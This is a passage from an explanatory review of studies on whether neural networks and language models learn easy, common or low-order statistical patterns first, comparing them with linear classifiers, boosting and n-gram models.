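The correlation with AlexNet is high given that AlexNet misclassified 45% of the test images and ResNet-50 only 24%. Hacohen and colleagues also compared the majority votes of the two sets of copies at points when the votes were equally accurate, and found that they were right on mostly the same images. After AlexNet's vote stopped improving at about 60% accuracy, ResNet-50 learned the remaining images that only AlexNet had got right, then learned images that neither had got right.

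Another experiment in the same paper used a convolutional network with every non-linear operation removed. A chain of linear operations is linear, so this network can only draw flat boundaries, like a linear classifier, however many layers it has. It reached 43% accuracy at telling apart five kinds of small mammal, compared with 56% for the original network. The original network first learned roughly the same images as the linear one, then kept improving after the linear one had stopped.

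The result with linear networks comes closest to supporting the claim that networks learn simple patterns first, because a linear function is simple in a well-defined sense. It has the same weakness as the comparison with random forests and support vector machines, since two models can be right about the same images for different reasons. But a linear network is a better comparison than a random forest because it has the original network's layers and filters and learns by gradient descent, so the two differ mainly in the functions they can compute.

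Despite the high correlations, the difficulty of some photographs depends on the architecture. Kwok and colleagues identified the photographs whose difficulty differed most consistently between architectures. For most of the difficulty scores, they could tell a VGG network from a residual network without error using only the eight most sensitive photographs, tested on scores from held-out runs. With the eight least sensitive photographs, they did no better than chance. The most sensitive photographs were also visibly harder than the least sensitive ones.

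Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, compared a wider range of networks, including fully connected ones and transformers. They trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10 and saved about 150,000 snapshots. Each snapshot assigns a probability to every class for each of the 50,000 training photographs, so it is a point in a 450,000-dimensional space. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in the distances between these points. Different architectures followed distinguishable paths, larger networks moved along them faster, and the choice of optimiser made little difference.

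Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because most networks start near complete uncertainty and end near the correct labels. But the networks' paths were quite different from the shortest path between those two points, which would raise the probability of the correct label at the same rate for every photograph. They departed from it in a similar way, as we'd expect if the networks learned some photographs before others in a similar order.

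Mao and colleagues also found that networks which had first fitted random labels quickly joined the usual path once they trained on the true ones. Sabanayagam and colleagues found that such a start leaves a more complicated decision boundary. Both can be true, because networks can make similar predictions on the training photographs and still have different boundaries elsewhere. Similarly, the optimiser can have little effect on those predictions and still matter on other data. Vasudeva and colleagues found that it matters mainly on unusual test data.

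### Changing the kind of learner

If the data alone determined the order in which examples are learned, any learner should follow that order. Hacohen and colleagues tested this with AdaBoost, which combines many weak models, here up to 100 linear classifiers. It trains them one at a time, each time giving more weight to the examples the previous classifier got wrong, and predicts by a weighted vote.

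They recorded how early in this sequence AdaBoost classified each CIFAR-10 photograph correctly, compared this with the networks' accessibility scores, and found a correlation of 0.35. Giving AdaBoost features from Inception-V3, a network already trained on ImageNet, made it much more accurate but lowered the correlation to 0.05. They concluded that the networks don't share an order only because every kind of classifier learns typical examples before atypical ones.

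This does not necessarily contradict Mangalam and Prabhu's finding that networks first learn what a shallow model gets right. Mangalam and Prabhu used the shallow model's answers at the end of its training, not the order in which examples are learned across boosting rounds. In two-class AdaBoost, the reweighting always gives the misclassified examples exactly half of the total weight. If the first classifier gets 10% of the examples wrong, the second gives that 10% as much weight as all the others together, and may well misclassify some of the easy ones. AdaBoost also trains its first linear classifier to completion before the second round, so everything that a linear classifier learns gradually under gradient descent is already learned in round one.

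A correlation of 0.35 is in fact compatible with a clear head start for shallow-learnable examples. Suppose a shallow model gets 40% of the photographs right and its order among them is meaningless, so that each photograph scores either 1 or 0. Suppose also that the networks' accessibility scores average 0.8 for the photographs it gets right and 0.6 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group. The correlation is then

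0.2 × √(0.4 × 0.6) / √(0.25² + 0.2² × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.36.

Hacohen and colleagues report that the networks also learned most of the examples that AdaBoost learned. The two results are compatible if shallow models and networks can learn largely the same photographs by simple means, but learn them in a different order.

The correlation of 0.05 needs another explanation. AdaBoost used features from a network that had been trained on 1.28 million other photographs, while the networks in the comparison started from pixels. Two photographs of frogs can be far apart as pixels and close together as features, so the two learners effectively had different data. The result shows that a photograph's difficulty depends on how it is represented, but it is weaker evidence about how boosting differs from gradient descent. One could isolate the effect of the learning method by using a learner that gives all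 examples equal weight throughout, such as a random forest whose trees grow one level at a time.

### Datasets without a shared order

Hacohen and colleagues also found cases where copies of the same network don't learn examples in the same order. One was an artificial dataset of striped patches, whose 12 classes differed in colour and stripe angle. The angles varied by up to 30 degrees within each class, so some classes overlapped. The agreement values formed a single hump at each stage of training, although two peaks partly reappeared on the test images at the end.

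In another dataset, each "image" consisted of 3,072 random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. Their mean was 0 in one class and 0.1 in the other. Here, whether one network classified an image correctly seemed independent of whether the others did.

A very simple rule tells these two classes apart. The sum of all the numbers in an image averages 0 in one class and 307.2 in the other, with a standard deviation of √3,072, or about 55.4. A threshold halfway between them, at 153.6, is 2.77 standard deviations from each average and misclassifies only about 0.3% of images. So even when a simple linear rule can classify a dataset, different networks can learn different examples first. This is probably because every image is its class average plus independent noise, so neither class has common or rare kinds of image. Which images a half-trained network gets right would then depend mostly on its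 starting weights.

With random labels on the small mammals, the two peaks disappeared as well. To measure how close a distribution is to having two peaks, Hacohen and colleagues used

kurtosis − skewness² − 1,

where kurtosis and skewness are standard measures of a distribution's tails and asymmetry. The score is 0 if every example has an agreement of exactly 0 or 1. If *N* copies succeed independently, with the same probability on every example, it works out at 2 − 2/*N*, whatever their accuracy. That is 1.98 for 100 copies. With true labels the score never rose above 0.22 during training, and with random labels it never fell below 1.07 on the training images.

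A score of 1.07 is far from what two peaks would give, but it is also well below 1.98, so the copies probably weren't fully independent. This agrees with Arpit and colleagues' result for random labels. The copies may have favoured the same classes at some stage.

Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, explicitly disagree with Hacohen and colleagues about random labels. They trained five copies of DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 and divided the number of images that all five got right by the number that at least one got right. This ratio grew more slowly with random labels than with true labels, but it was still higher than it would be if the networks learned independently of one another.

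The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because a distribution can have a single hump even when the copies aren't independent. Suppose the probability that a copy is right varies evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 across examples. With 100 copies, the agreement values form one broad hump with a score of about 1.1. Yet the ratio for five copies is 5.1%, compared with 3.2% if every example had a probability of 0.5. Random labels weaken the shared order but don't seem to remove it.

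Pliushch and colleagues took the remaining agreement as a sign that the learning order comes from the images. They found that how early an image is learned correlates with the number of segments in it, the strength of its edges, the entropy of its brightness values and the number of frequency components needed to reconstruct it. These properties describe how simple the image is, which differs from how simple a rule is needed to classify it. A plain picture of a rare bird may need a special exception to the rule, while a simple rule may be enough to recognize an obvious truck in a cluttered street scene.

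### Examples that help one another

Hacohen and colleagues did not explain why some examples are easy, but noted that the same example can be easy in one dataset and hard in another. Kishida and Nakayama (2019), in *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training*, had already proposed an explanation. If a dataset has many white dogs and few black ones, the white dogs produce similar gradients, which dominate the early updates. The network then learns white dogs first, even though black dogs are no more complicated.

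One study ranked images by their average loss early in training across ten runs, then compared the easiest tenth with the hardest tenth. The easy images looked alike and the hard ones were varied. Both groups were largely the same across different convolutional networks. But the easiest images changed during training. For three networks on CIFAR-10, only 13% to 24% of the images in the easiest tenth at the start of training were also in the easiest tenth at the end, compared with 10% expected by chance.

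Chatterjee and Zielinski, in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, worked this idea out in more detail. In one case, they train a linear model on four examples. Each example has one input that is zero in the other three and one input that all four share. Each example's gradient is equally large for the weights of its two inputs. Averaging the four gradients leaves the gradient for the shared weight unchanged but divides the gradient for each individual weight by four. The shared weight therefore grows four times as fast and ends at 0.8, while the individual weights end at 0.2.

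The effect is much stronger with two layers. Suppose each weight is the product of two numbers that both start at 0.01. The gradient for each number is proportional to the other, so both grow exponentially, and the pair for the shared input grows at four times the rate. By the time the numbers in that pair have grown a hundredfold, to about 1, the other numbers have grown only by a factor of 100^(1/4), to about 0.03. The weight on the shared input is then about 1, and the other weights are about 0.001.

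To measure how much examples have in common, Chatterjee and Zielinski compare the length of the average gradient with the lengths of the individual gradients *g*ᵢ:

*m* × ‖average of *g*ᵢ‖² / average of ‖*g*ᵢ‖²,

where *m* is the number of examples. The result is roughly the number of examples, itself included, that a step on one example helps. It is 1 if all the gradients are perpendicular and *m* if they are identical. In the linear example, it is 4 × 1.25 / 2 = 2.5.

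The measure of gradient alignment for ResNet-50 was around 20 on a sample of 50,000 ImageNet photographs while the loss was falling, with a peak of about 40. It usually stayed below 5 when random pixels replaced the photographs. The measure doesn't always separate photographs from random pixels this well. For AlexNet, it reached 40 even on random pixels because the gradients in the upper layers lined up, while those in the first layer stayed nearly perpendicular.

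They also tested the idea by changing the training method. For each weight, they used the median of the gradients from three small batches instead of the average. This removes a gradient that comes from only one batch but keeps one common to all three. On ImageNet with half the images replaced by noise, ordinary training fitted both halves almost equally well, while the altered method learned the real images but not the noise. This is better evidence for a cause than the correlations are, but the experiment compared real images with noise, not simple patterns with complex ones.

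### Testing ease with a different training set

To test whether the same examples are easy for different networks, Chatterjee and Zielinski trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet eight times, stopping each time at 50% training accuracy. All eight networks got 252,186 of the 1,281,167 images right, and all eight got 248,551 wrong. If their errors had been independent, each group would have contained about 5,000 images.

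They then trained AlexNet on one image at a time, using 500 easy images and 500 hard ones. It took an average of 43.1 steps to fit an easy image and 40.8 to fit a hard one, a difference that was not statistically significant. They concluded that an image is easy or hard only relative to the other training examples.

The experiment rules out some explanations, for example that easy images produce larger gradients. But a network can fit a single image by raising the score of one class for every input, without learning anything about the image. The number of steps needed to fit an image therefore doesn't measure how simple a pattern the network would need to recognise similar images.

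In another test, they built one dataset from images that most of the eight networks got right and another from images that most got wrong. A network trained on the easy dataset classified 71% of new easy images correctly, while one trained on the hard dataset classified only 17% of those easy images correctly. They see this as evidence against the idea that training works by trying out functions of increasing complexity. If it did, they argue, easy examples would be far from the decision boundary and hard ones close to it, so a boundary learned from the hard examples should also classify the easy ones correctly.

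Hard examples can be exceptions to the simple rule, but that argument assumes they lie close to its boundary. In the mango data, the ten hard cases are the five overripe mangoes and the five mislabeled ones, and every soft mango among them is labeled "bad". A classifier trained on these ten would learn that soft mangoes are bad and would misclassify most of the other 90, even if a network trained on all 100 first learns a straight-line boundary. The proportions of the 1,000 classes probably also differ between the two ImageNet datasets, because networks learn some classes before others. The 17% is therefore weak evidence against the simple-first claim.

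The stronger objection to the claim is that networks could learn common patterns first even if those patterns aren't simple. In the linear example, the shared input is no simpler than the others. Chatterjee and Zielinski suggest that a network's function may become more complicated during training just because the network fits more and more examples, starting with those that have the most in common.

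But being common can't be enough to make a pattern easy to learn either. In the parity problem, one rule covers every example, yet gradient descent makes almost no progress. Training on one example helps the network learn others only if it can already detect some of what they share. What it can detect early on depends on its architecture and starting weights, so simplicity may matter too.

### The layer where a prediction settles

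Baldock and colleagues, in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, connect the order in which examples are learned with what happens inside a trained network. After each layer, they find the 30 training examples whose representations are closest to that of a given image, and take the most common class among them. The image's prediction depth is the earliest layer at which this class matches the network's final answer and keeps matching it at every later layer. A depth of 0 means that the nearest neighbours in the raw pixels already agree with the network.

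Across four image datasets and three architectures, the networks on average settled earlier in training on images with a smaller prediction depth. Prediction depth was also consistent between random starts and between architectures, although the two convolutional networks agreed with each other more than VGG did with a fully connected network.

A vote among nearest neighbours is a shallow model, so this result resembles Mangalam and Prabhu's. In addition, the later layers don't change the outcome on images where the shallow model and the network agree. The result also fits the idea that easy examples have a lot in common with other examples.

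Baldock and colleagues use prediction depth to link easy examples to simple functions. Images with a smaller prediction depth lay further from the decision boundary, with a correlation of −0.69 on CIFAR-10. They call the function "locally simpler" around such images and note that networks usually learn these images earlier. But they measured the distances after training, and images learned early had more time to move away from the boundary, so the result doesn't establish that the function was simple around those images when the network learned them.

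"Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty" found that an image's prediction depth, the layer at which the network's prediction settles, can change when the image moves into the training set. Images of small garden birds settled in an early layer in both cases. A bird flying against a blue sky settled early as an aeroplane when the network hadn't trained on it, and late as a bird when it had. Ostriches settled late when they were new to the network, and early when it had trained on them with their label. A single ranking from easy to hard can't represent all of these cases, because difficulty depends on whether the network has to predict an image's label or fit one it has been given.

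### Learning order in language models

Consistent learning orders also appear in language models. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, studied preference tuning, in which a model trains on pairs of responses to a prompt, with one response marked as better. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the model gives to response *y*, and π₀(*y*) the probability before tuning. They count a pair as learned from the step after which

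β log[π(better) / π₀(better)] − β log[π(worse) / π₀(worse)] > 0.4

always holds, where β is a constant. They measured this step for 300 pairs that the models hadn't trained on, in 40 runs made up of four models and ten random subsets of the training data for each. The order was consistent across the runs.

The reason for the order is less clear. All four models had already trained on large amounts of text, so a pair may be easy because that training included similar text. A response's probability is also a product over its words, so long responses could cross a fixed threshold sooner. Wrong labels don't seem to be the main source of difficulty, because the hardest 40% of pairs still harmed performance after Gao and colleagues swapped the labels. Difficulty also depended on model size. When models were trained on pairs from easiest to hardest, one with 3 billion weights did best after 64%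 of the pairs and one with 14 billion did best after 81%.

In a larger test, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed ten models with 410 million to 13 billion weights through their initial training on text. It recorded when each model first passed 80% accuracy on each of 91 small tasks, such as copying a word, forming a plural or naming a country's capital. The order in which models passed the tasks was similar, with a rank correlation between pairs of models that averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, including pairs trained on different data. Every model learned copying early and multi-step reasoning late. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) likewise found that models with three different architectures went through the same phases of behavior.

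How much models agree on the order in which they learn tasks depends on what counts as learning a task. Liu and colleagues found substantially lower correlations when they counted a task as learned at a fixed fraction of a model's own best accuracy rather than at a fixed accuracy threshold. They suggest that a weak model can reach that fraction early without being able to do the task. But the fixed threshold can overstate agreement, because they placed all the tasks a model never learned together at the end of its order. Two models that fail at the same tasks therefore look more alike, whatever order they learned the others in.

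Thirty-eight of the tasks combined simpler ones, such as translating a word and then spelling it backwards, which gives "complex" a definite meaning. In 54 of 76 comparisons, models learned the combined task no earlier than its parts. Some of this follows from the scoring, which counts a task as learned once accuracy passes 80%. A model that gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, with independent errors, gets the combination right 72% of the time, so it passes on both parts but not on the whole. The 22 exceptions are harder to explain. In 19 of them, models learned the combined task before one of its parts, and in three, all involving the task of giving a word's first letter, they learned it before both.

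## Comparison with linear classifiers and word-sequence counts

Two models can get mostly the same examples right just because both are accurate. On a task with two classes, classifiers that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of the examples. Testing whether a network learns something simple first therefore requires measuring how much of its success a simpler model accounts for, beyond this unavoidable overlap. Kalimeris and colleagues devised a measure for this and used it to compare networks with linear classifiers. Other researchers have compared language models with tables of how often words follow one another, which allow more direct tests.

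### Performance correlation

Suppose half of the mangoes are good and half are bad. Let *Y* be a mango's label, *F* the network's prediction and *L* the linear classifier's prediction. Entropy, written *H*, measures uncertainty in bits. Before we see any prediction, *H*(*Y*) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information

*I*(*F*;*Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*F*)

is the amount by which the network's prediction reduces that uncertainty. The conditional mutual information

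*I*(*F*;*Y*|*L*) = *H*(*Y*|*L*) − *H*(*Y*|*F*,*L*)

is the further reduction we get from the network's prediction when we already know the linear classifier's. Performance correlation is the difference between the two:

μ = *I*(*F*;*Y*) − *I*(*F*;*Y*|*L*).

μ is the part of the network's information about the labels that the linear classifier already provides. If μ equals *I*(*F*;*Y*), the network's prediction adds no information about the labels beyond the linear classifier's.

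If the network is right about 80% of the good mangoes and 80% of the bad ones, the remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits, so *I*(*F*;*Y*) is 0.278 bits. If the linear classifier is also right 80% of the time, the performance correlation depends on how the two sets of errors overlap.

| Errors of the two classifiers | Network's information | Part it adds to the linear classifier's | Performance correlation | Share explained |
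|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same mangoes | 0.278 | 0 | 0.278 | 100% |
| Independent, given the label | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.096 | 34% |
| Never on the same mango | 0.278 | 0.322 | −0.044 | −16% |

In the second row, the classifiers agree on 68% of the mangoes and are right on 94% of those. On the other 32% they disagree, which leaves a full bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.540 bits, so the network adds 0.722 − 0.540 = 0.182 bits of information.

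μ is negative in the third row because the two predictions together give more information about the label than the sum of what each gives alone. Whenever they agree, they are right. Kalimeris and colleagues note that μ can be negative, but expect this not to happen when both classifiers are accurate enough. In this example, 80% accuracy is slightly too low, but 85% would be enough.

The rate at which the two classifiers agree can understate how much of the network's success the linear classifier explains, which is why the paper uses a different measure. If a network gives the linear classifier's answer but flips it at random 30% of the time, the two agree on only 70% of mangoes. Yet all the information the network's answers carry about the labels comes from the linear classifier, so the share explained is 100%. The measure ignores any behaviour unrelated to the labels. This is useful for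 explaining a network's success, but a score of 100% doesn't mean the network's function is linear.

### Four tasks with two classes

Kalimeris and colleagues trained networks on three image tasks and an artificial one. The image tasks were to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, animals from objects in CIFAR-10, and the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. In the artificial task, each input is a list of 100 random numbers. To get its label, they added one weighted sum of the numbers to the sine of another and took the sign of the result. They used convolutional networks for the images and a fully connected network for the artificial data, and trained them using plain SGD with a small learning rate and ten random starts for each task.

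They defined *T*₀ as the first step at which the network had as much information about the test labels as the linear classifier did. Until then, the performance correlation stayed close to the network's total information, so the linear classifier explained nearly all of the network's success. Afterwards, the network kept improving, while the performance correlation levelled off near the linear classifier's information.

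To see how much of this overlap would come from accuracy alone, they replaced the linear classifier with a null model that had as much information about the labels but made its errors at random.

| Task | Best linear accuracy | Share explained at *T*₀ by linear classifier | Share explained at *T*₀ by null model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Animals or objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
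| First or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Sum plus sine | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The linear classifier did much better than the null model on every task. The null model's share depends mostly on accuracy. If the errors were independent, the rounded accuracies would give shares of 0.52, 0.24, 0.03 and 0.34. The paper's main text assigns the figures 0.80 and 0.31 to the first-or-last-five task, but the full results in its appendix assign them to animals and objects. The appendix is almost certainly right, because the null model is correct only 58% of the time on the first-or-last-five task and so could explain only about 3%.

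By *T*₀, between a fifth and a quarter of the network's information came from outside the linear classifier, so the network had started to learn non-linear patterns before it matched the best linear model. Kalimeris and colleagues call the separation clean but not perfect.

The result for the first and last five classes needs two qualifications. First, the researchers did not choose their linear classifier independently of the network. Many linear classifiers do about equally well on this task, so they trained theirs to reproduce the network's answers at *T*₀ instead of the true labels. Because they made the comparison on test images, the result still shows that some linear classifier accounts for most of the network's early success. Second, a classifier that is right 58% of the time provides only about 0.018 bits of information about the label, while a larger network that reached over 90%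 on the same task provides at least 0.53 bits. The linear phase therefore covers less than 4% of what a good network eventually learns about these labels.

### Whether the network keeps the linear classifier

Kalimeris and colleagues took the plateau after *T*₀ as a sign that the network retains the linear classifier's information about the labels, even while it fits its whole training set. But a very accurate network would show such a plateau whether or not it had retained anything in particular. If the network made no errors, its predictions would be the labels themselves, and no other classifier could add information about them. The performance correlation would then equal the linear classifier's total information about the labels, for any linear classifier.

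Suppose a linear classifier is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the network's. A network with 80% accuracy would still appear to have kept 34% of the linear classifier's information, rising to 62%, 80% and 96% at accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99%. The null-model results are all for *T*₀, so we can't use them to work out how much of the later plateau comes from accuracy. The performance correlation didn't dip midway, when the networks were still making many errors, and this is better evidence for retention.

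The same problem affects an experiment with more complex comparison models. Kalimeris and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network to distinguish the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, and compared it with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. They trained the smaller networks on the large network's answers from the end of its training. The three performance correlations started close to the large network's total information and then levelled off one after another, starting with the two-layer model's.

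Kalimeris and colleagues see this as support for a general conjecture that SGD learns functions of increasing complexity. However, the performance correlation can't exceed the smaller model's own information about the labels, so each curve has to level off at or below that limit. Less accurate models have lower limits, which a steadily improving network reaches sooner. We would therefore expect plateaus in this order from the differences in accuracy.

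The null-model comparison is more informative. The six-layer network explained 0.72 of the large network's information at the point where their performance matched, compared with 0.40 for a null model. The figures were 0.72 and 0.31 for the four-layer network, and 0.68 and 0.20 for the two-layer network. The smaller networks therefore shared more with the large one than accuracy alone would produce. But all of them are convolutional networks trained by gradient descent, so part of the similarity may come from their common design rather than the simplicity of the smaller ones. Kalimeris and colleagues also acknowledge that the number of layers may be an imperfect measure of simplicity.

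### Complicated boundaries and bad starting weights

Kalimeris and colleagues warn that the decision boundary may be very complex early in training, and that their results don't imply it is linear. In one example, they used data that lay almost along a single line and labelled it with a linear rule, with 10% of the labels wrong. After a few hundred steps, the network's predictions on the data closely matched a linear classifier's, but its boundary was highly irregular away from the data. When they spread the data over the whole plane, the boundary became straighter early in training and only later bent around the wrongly labelled points. Photographs fill only a small part of their 3,072-dimensional space, so they may be more like the first example than the second.

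The order also depends on the starting weights. With the data spread over the plane, the researchers prepared two networks that each classified 88% of the training points correctly. They trained one for 100 steps from random weights and fitted the other to the training points plus extra points with random labels. Further training of the second network fitted the remaining training points but didn't improve its accuracy on new data. So SGD doesn't bring a network back to a simple function from every starting point, and any claim that it learns simple functions first has to assume ordinary random starting weights.

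They also proved that memorisation leaves a simple rule intact in one setting with a linear classifier. Each example's first number matches its label (+1 or −1) with probability 1 − *p*, and one random position among a very large number of others contains a 1. A classifier could fit the training set using only the random positions, but it would then do no better than guessing on new data.

If the weights start at zero and *p* is 0.1, however, SGD gives the first number a weight of about 0.8. For most training examples labelled +1, the first number contributes 0.8 to the target output of 1, and the example's random position contributes the other 0.2. If the first number is wrong, it contributes −0.8 and the random position contributes 1.8. The classifier therefore fits every training example. A new example almost always has its 1 in a position that no training example used, so the first number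 determines the output and accuracy on new data is 90%.

Memorisation is harmless here because what the classifier memorises almost never recurs. The theorem also concerns a model that is linear throughout, so it supports the claim about retention but can't explain why a deep network would start by learning a linear function.

### What the measure adds to counting easy examples

Kalimeris and colleagues say their work differs from Mangalam and Prabhu's because it concerns the complexity of the learned functions, not of the examples. But they estimate μ by counting how often each of the eight combinations of *F*, *L* and *Y* occurs in the test set, which gives Mangalam and Prabhu's table of four counts for each of the two labels. Two classifiers can therefore have a high performance correlation even if they recognise frogs by different clues.

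The measure improves on the earlier ratio in other ways. If a network gives the same answer for every image, its answers provide no information about the labels, so favouring one class can't by itself produce a high score. The measure also gives the explained part as a share of the total, which shows how much is left unexplained. Like the experiment with networks that contain only linear operations, it uses a comparison model that is simple in a well-defined sense.

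To find out whether a network relies on the same patterns as a simpler model, we should compare more than their right and wrong answers, or change the data so that only simple patterns remain. Researchers have done both with language models.

### Word frequencies and short sequences

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The simplest comparison model, called a unigram model, ignores the preceding text and gives each token a probability equal to its share of the training text. A bigram model predicts each token from the one before it. If "of" occurs 1,000 times and "the" follows it 250 times, the bigram probability of "the" after "of" is 0.25. In general, an *n*-gram model predicts a token from the *n* − 1 tokens before it. We know exactly how such a model makes its predictions, and we can compare its probabilities with a network's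 token by token.

The early stage is visible in the text that networks produce. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five transformers, each with 124 million weights, for a million steps. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens they generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". The models' predictions were most similar to unigram predictions around step 1,000, then successively to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram predictions. The five runs resembled one another most when they were closest to the unigram model.

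Michaelov and colleagues found the same order in 1,418 snapshots of transformers and models with two other architectures, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion weights. They correlated the log-probability each model gave a word with the word's *n*-gram log-probability, using sentences that weren't in the training data. The correlation with unigrams peaked first, and the correlations with longer *n*-grams peaked later.

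Any two models that predict text well will agree to some extent, so a high correlation alone would be weak evidence. But the correlation with shorter sequences fell as the correlation with longer ones rose, and growing accuracy can't easily explain the fall. The early models must have relied more heavily on word frequency than the later ones did.

They then predicted each model's log-probabilities from three quantities: the word's unigram log-probability, its 5-gram log-probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. In the first phase of training, the unigram weight rose sharply from about zero, while the 5-gram weight dipped slightly. In the second phase, the unigram weight fell and the 5-gram weight rose. In the third, both began to settle. At the unigram peak, the three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. That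 share then fell, most for the largest models, but never dropped below 50%.

These shares cover everything the model predicts, including its mistakes, while the 0.74 to 0.80 for linear classifiers concern only information about the correct label. The two sets of figures therefore aren't comparable, and the shares come closer to showing that the early model computes something like the simple one. Fully trained models still gave common words more probability than their 5-gram frequencies would justify, though larger models moved further from the unigram predictions than small ones did.

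### Text that contains only simple patterns

A language model whose predictions on real text resemble a bigram model's might still be using longer patterns that happen to give similar answers. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) tested this with artificial text generated from *n*-gram models. The unigram text consists of tokens drawn at random in their usual proportions, and in the bigram text each token depends only on the one before. Such text lacks longer patterns, so a model that relies on them may predict it badly.

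The Pythia models have between 14 million and 12 billion weights, and their developers released snapshots from throughout training. When the models were tested on unigram and bigram text, the loss fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024 and then fell again. The low point came earlier for unigram text than for bigram text. This first fall and rise took up less than 1% of the 143,000-step training run.

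The rise in loss suggests that the models had begun to predict patterns that the artificial text didn't contain. Belrose and colleagues speculate that this is a form of forgetting, in which more sophisticated features eclipse the simple statistics. But a model could retain the word frequencies and still do worse on jumbled text because it now combines them with patterns from real language.

They attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in which a model uses the earlier part of a text to infer what kind of text it is. In the largest model's later snapshots, the loss fell from the beginning of a jumbled sequence to its end, as we'd expect if the model were adapting to the jumble. Good performance on simple text early in training therefore shows that the model depends on simple statistics, but later in training it can come from in-context learning. The pattern was less clear for longer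 n-grams. The loss didn't rise on either 3-gram or 4-gram text, though it levelled off for a while on 3-gram text.

Belrose and colleagues ran a similar test on image classifiers. They proved that *n*-gram frequencies are the text equivalent of the averages and correlations used to describe images. They then edited CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, changing each as little as possible, so that their pixel averages and correlations matched those of another class. After 1,024 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited photographs to the new class. Random guessing would assign 10% to the new class, and a network that ignored these statistics would assign fewer. Networks became less sensitive to such edits later in training.

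This is better evidence of what a network uses than agreement on easy examples, because the researchers changed the statistics and the predictions changed with them. The result varies by dataset, however. For photographs of house numbers, no network ever did better than chance on artificial images that reproduced only the simplest statistics, the values of individual pixels. Belrose and colleagues suggest that the colours, fonts and backgrounds vary too much for such statistics to identify a digit. Networks may therefore skip the simplest statistics when these carry little information about the labels.

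### Simple models inside finished ones

If a network retains the simple model it learned early, we might be able to find that model among its weights. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for small sets of weights that make bigram predictions when the other weights in the search are set to zero. The search excluded some scaling weights and the weights that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers, which were all kept unchanged.

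They found such subnetworks in every model they tried, up to about a billion weights. They measured how closely a subnetwork matched bigram predictions by correlating its surprisals with those of a bigram model. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights they searched had a correlation of 0.959 with bigram predictions, compared with 0.632 for the full model. The match stopped improving once a subnetwork had around 10 million weights, regardless of the full model's size.

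The subnetworks also continued to reproduce bigram predictions after the full model had moved away from them. In the same Pythia model, the subnetworks matched bigram predictions best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model did. With 500,000 weights, the correlation was 0.949 at that point and 0.919 at step 143,000. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model reuses some of these weights for more nuanced predictions, which makes the bigram information harder to extract.

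Finding a subnetwork that makes bigram predictions isn't enough to show that the model uses it, because the search selects whichever weights best produce those predictions. Chang and Bergen could find subnetworks that correlated highly with the bigram predictions in models with random weights, particularly after adding the token weights from a trained model. But removing the bigram subnetwork from a trained model badly damaged its predictions and left it repeating a single common token, while removing a random set of weights of the same size and layout had almost no effect. The subnetwork's weights therefore matter to the trained model, although they may do more than make bigram predictions.

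Word frequencies survive in an even simpler form. In the last step of its computation, a language model multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix to get a score for each token. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a single list of numbers, or direction, that produces approximately the unigram probabilities when a model multiplies it by this matrix. It wasn't present in the Pythia models at the start of training, but it emerged within a few hundred to a few thousand steps. They also found it in finished Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the largest with 405 billion weights. A model's probability for a token *w* is then approximately proportional to

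(unigram probability of *w*)^λ × (a factor that depends on the context),

where λ measures how strongly the model relies on word frequency. It was higher after "In this world, we can find the" than after "In the Louvre, we can find the", which gives more information about the next word. It also stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words of a passage. Reducing λ improved one model's answers to mathematics problems, while increasing it or making a change of the same size in a random direction made them worse. So language models keep the first thing they learn and still use it when the context tells them little. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, though, λ became negative after enough context, which means that the model had learned to correct for word frequency by making common words less likely.

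### Short sequences, common patterns and simple rules

These experiments support the simple-first claim if "simple" means having low-order statistics, but not if it means having a short description. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a complete bigram table has 2.5 billion entries. The rule that every opening bracket needs a closing one fits in one sentence, but no *n*-gram model of fixed length can capture it when the brackets are far apart.

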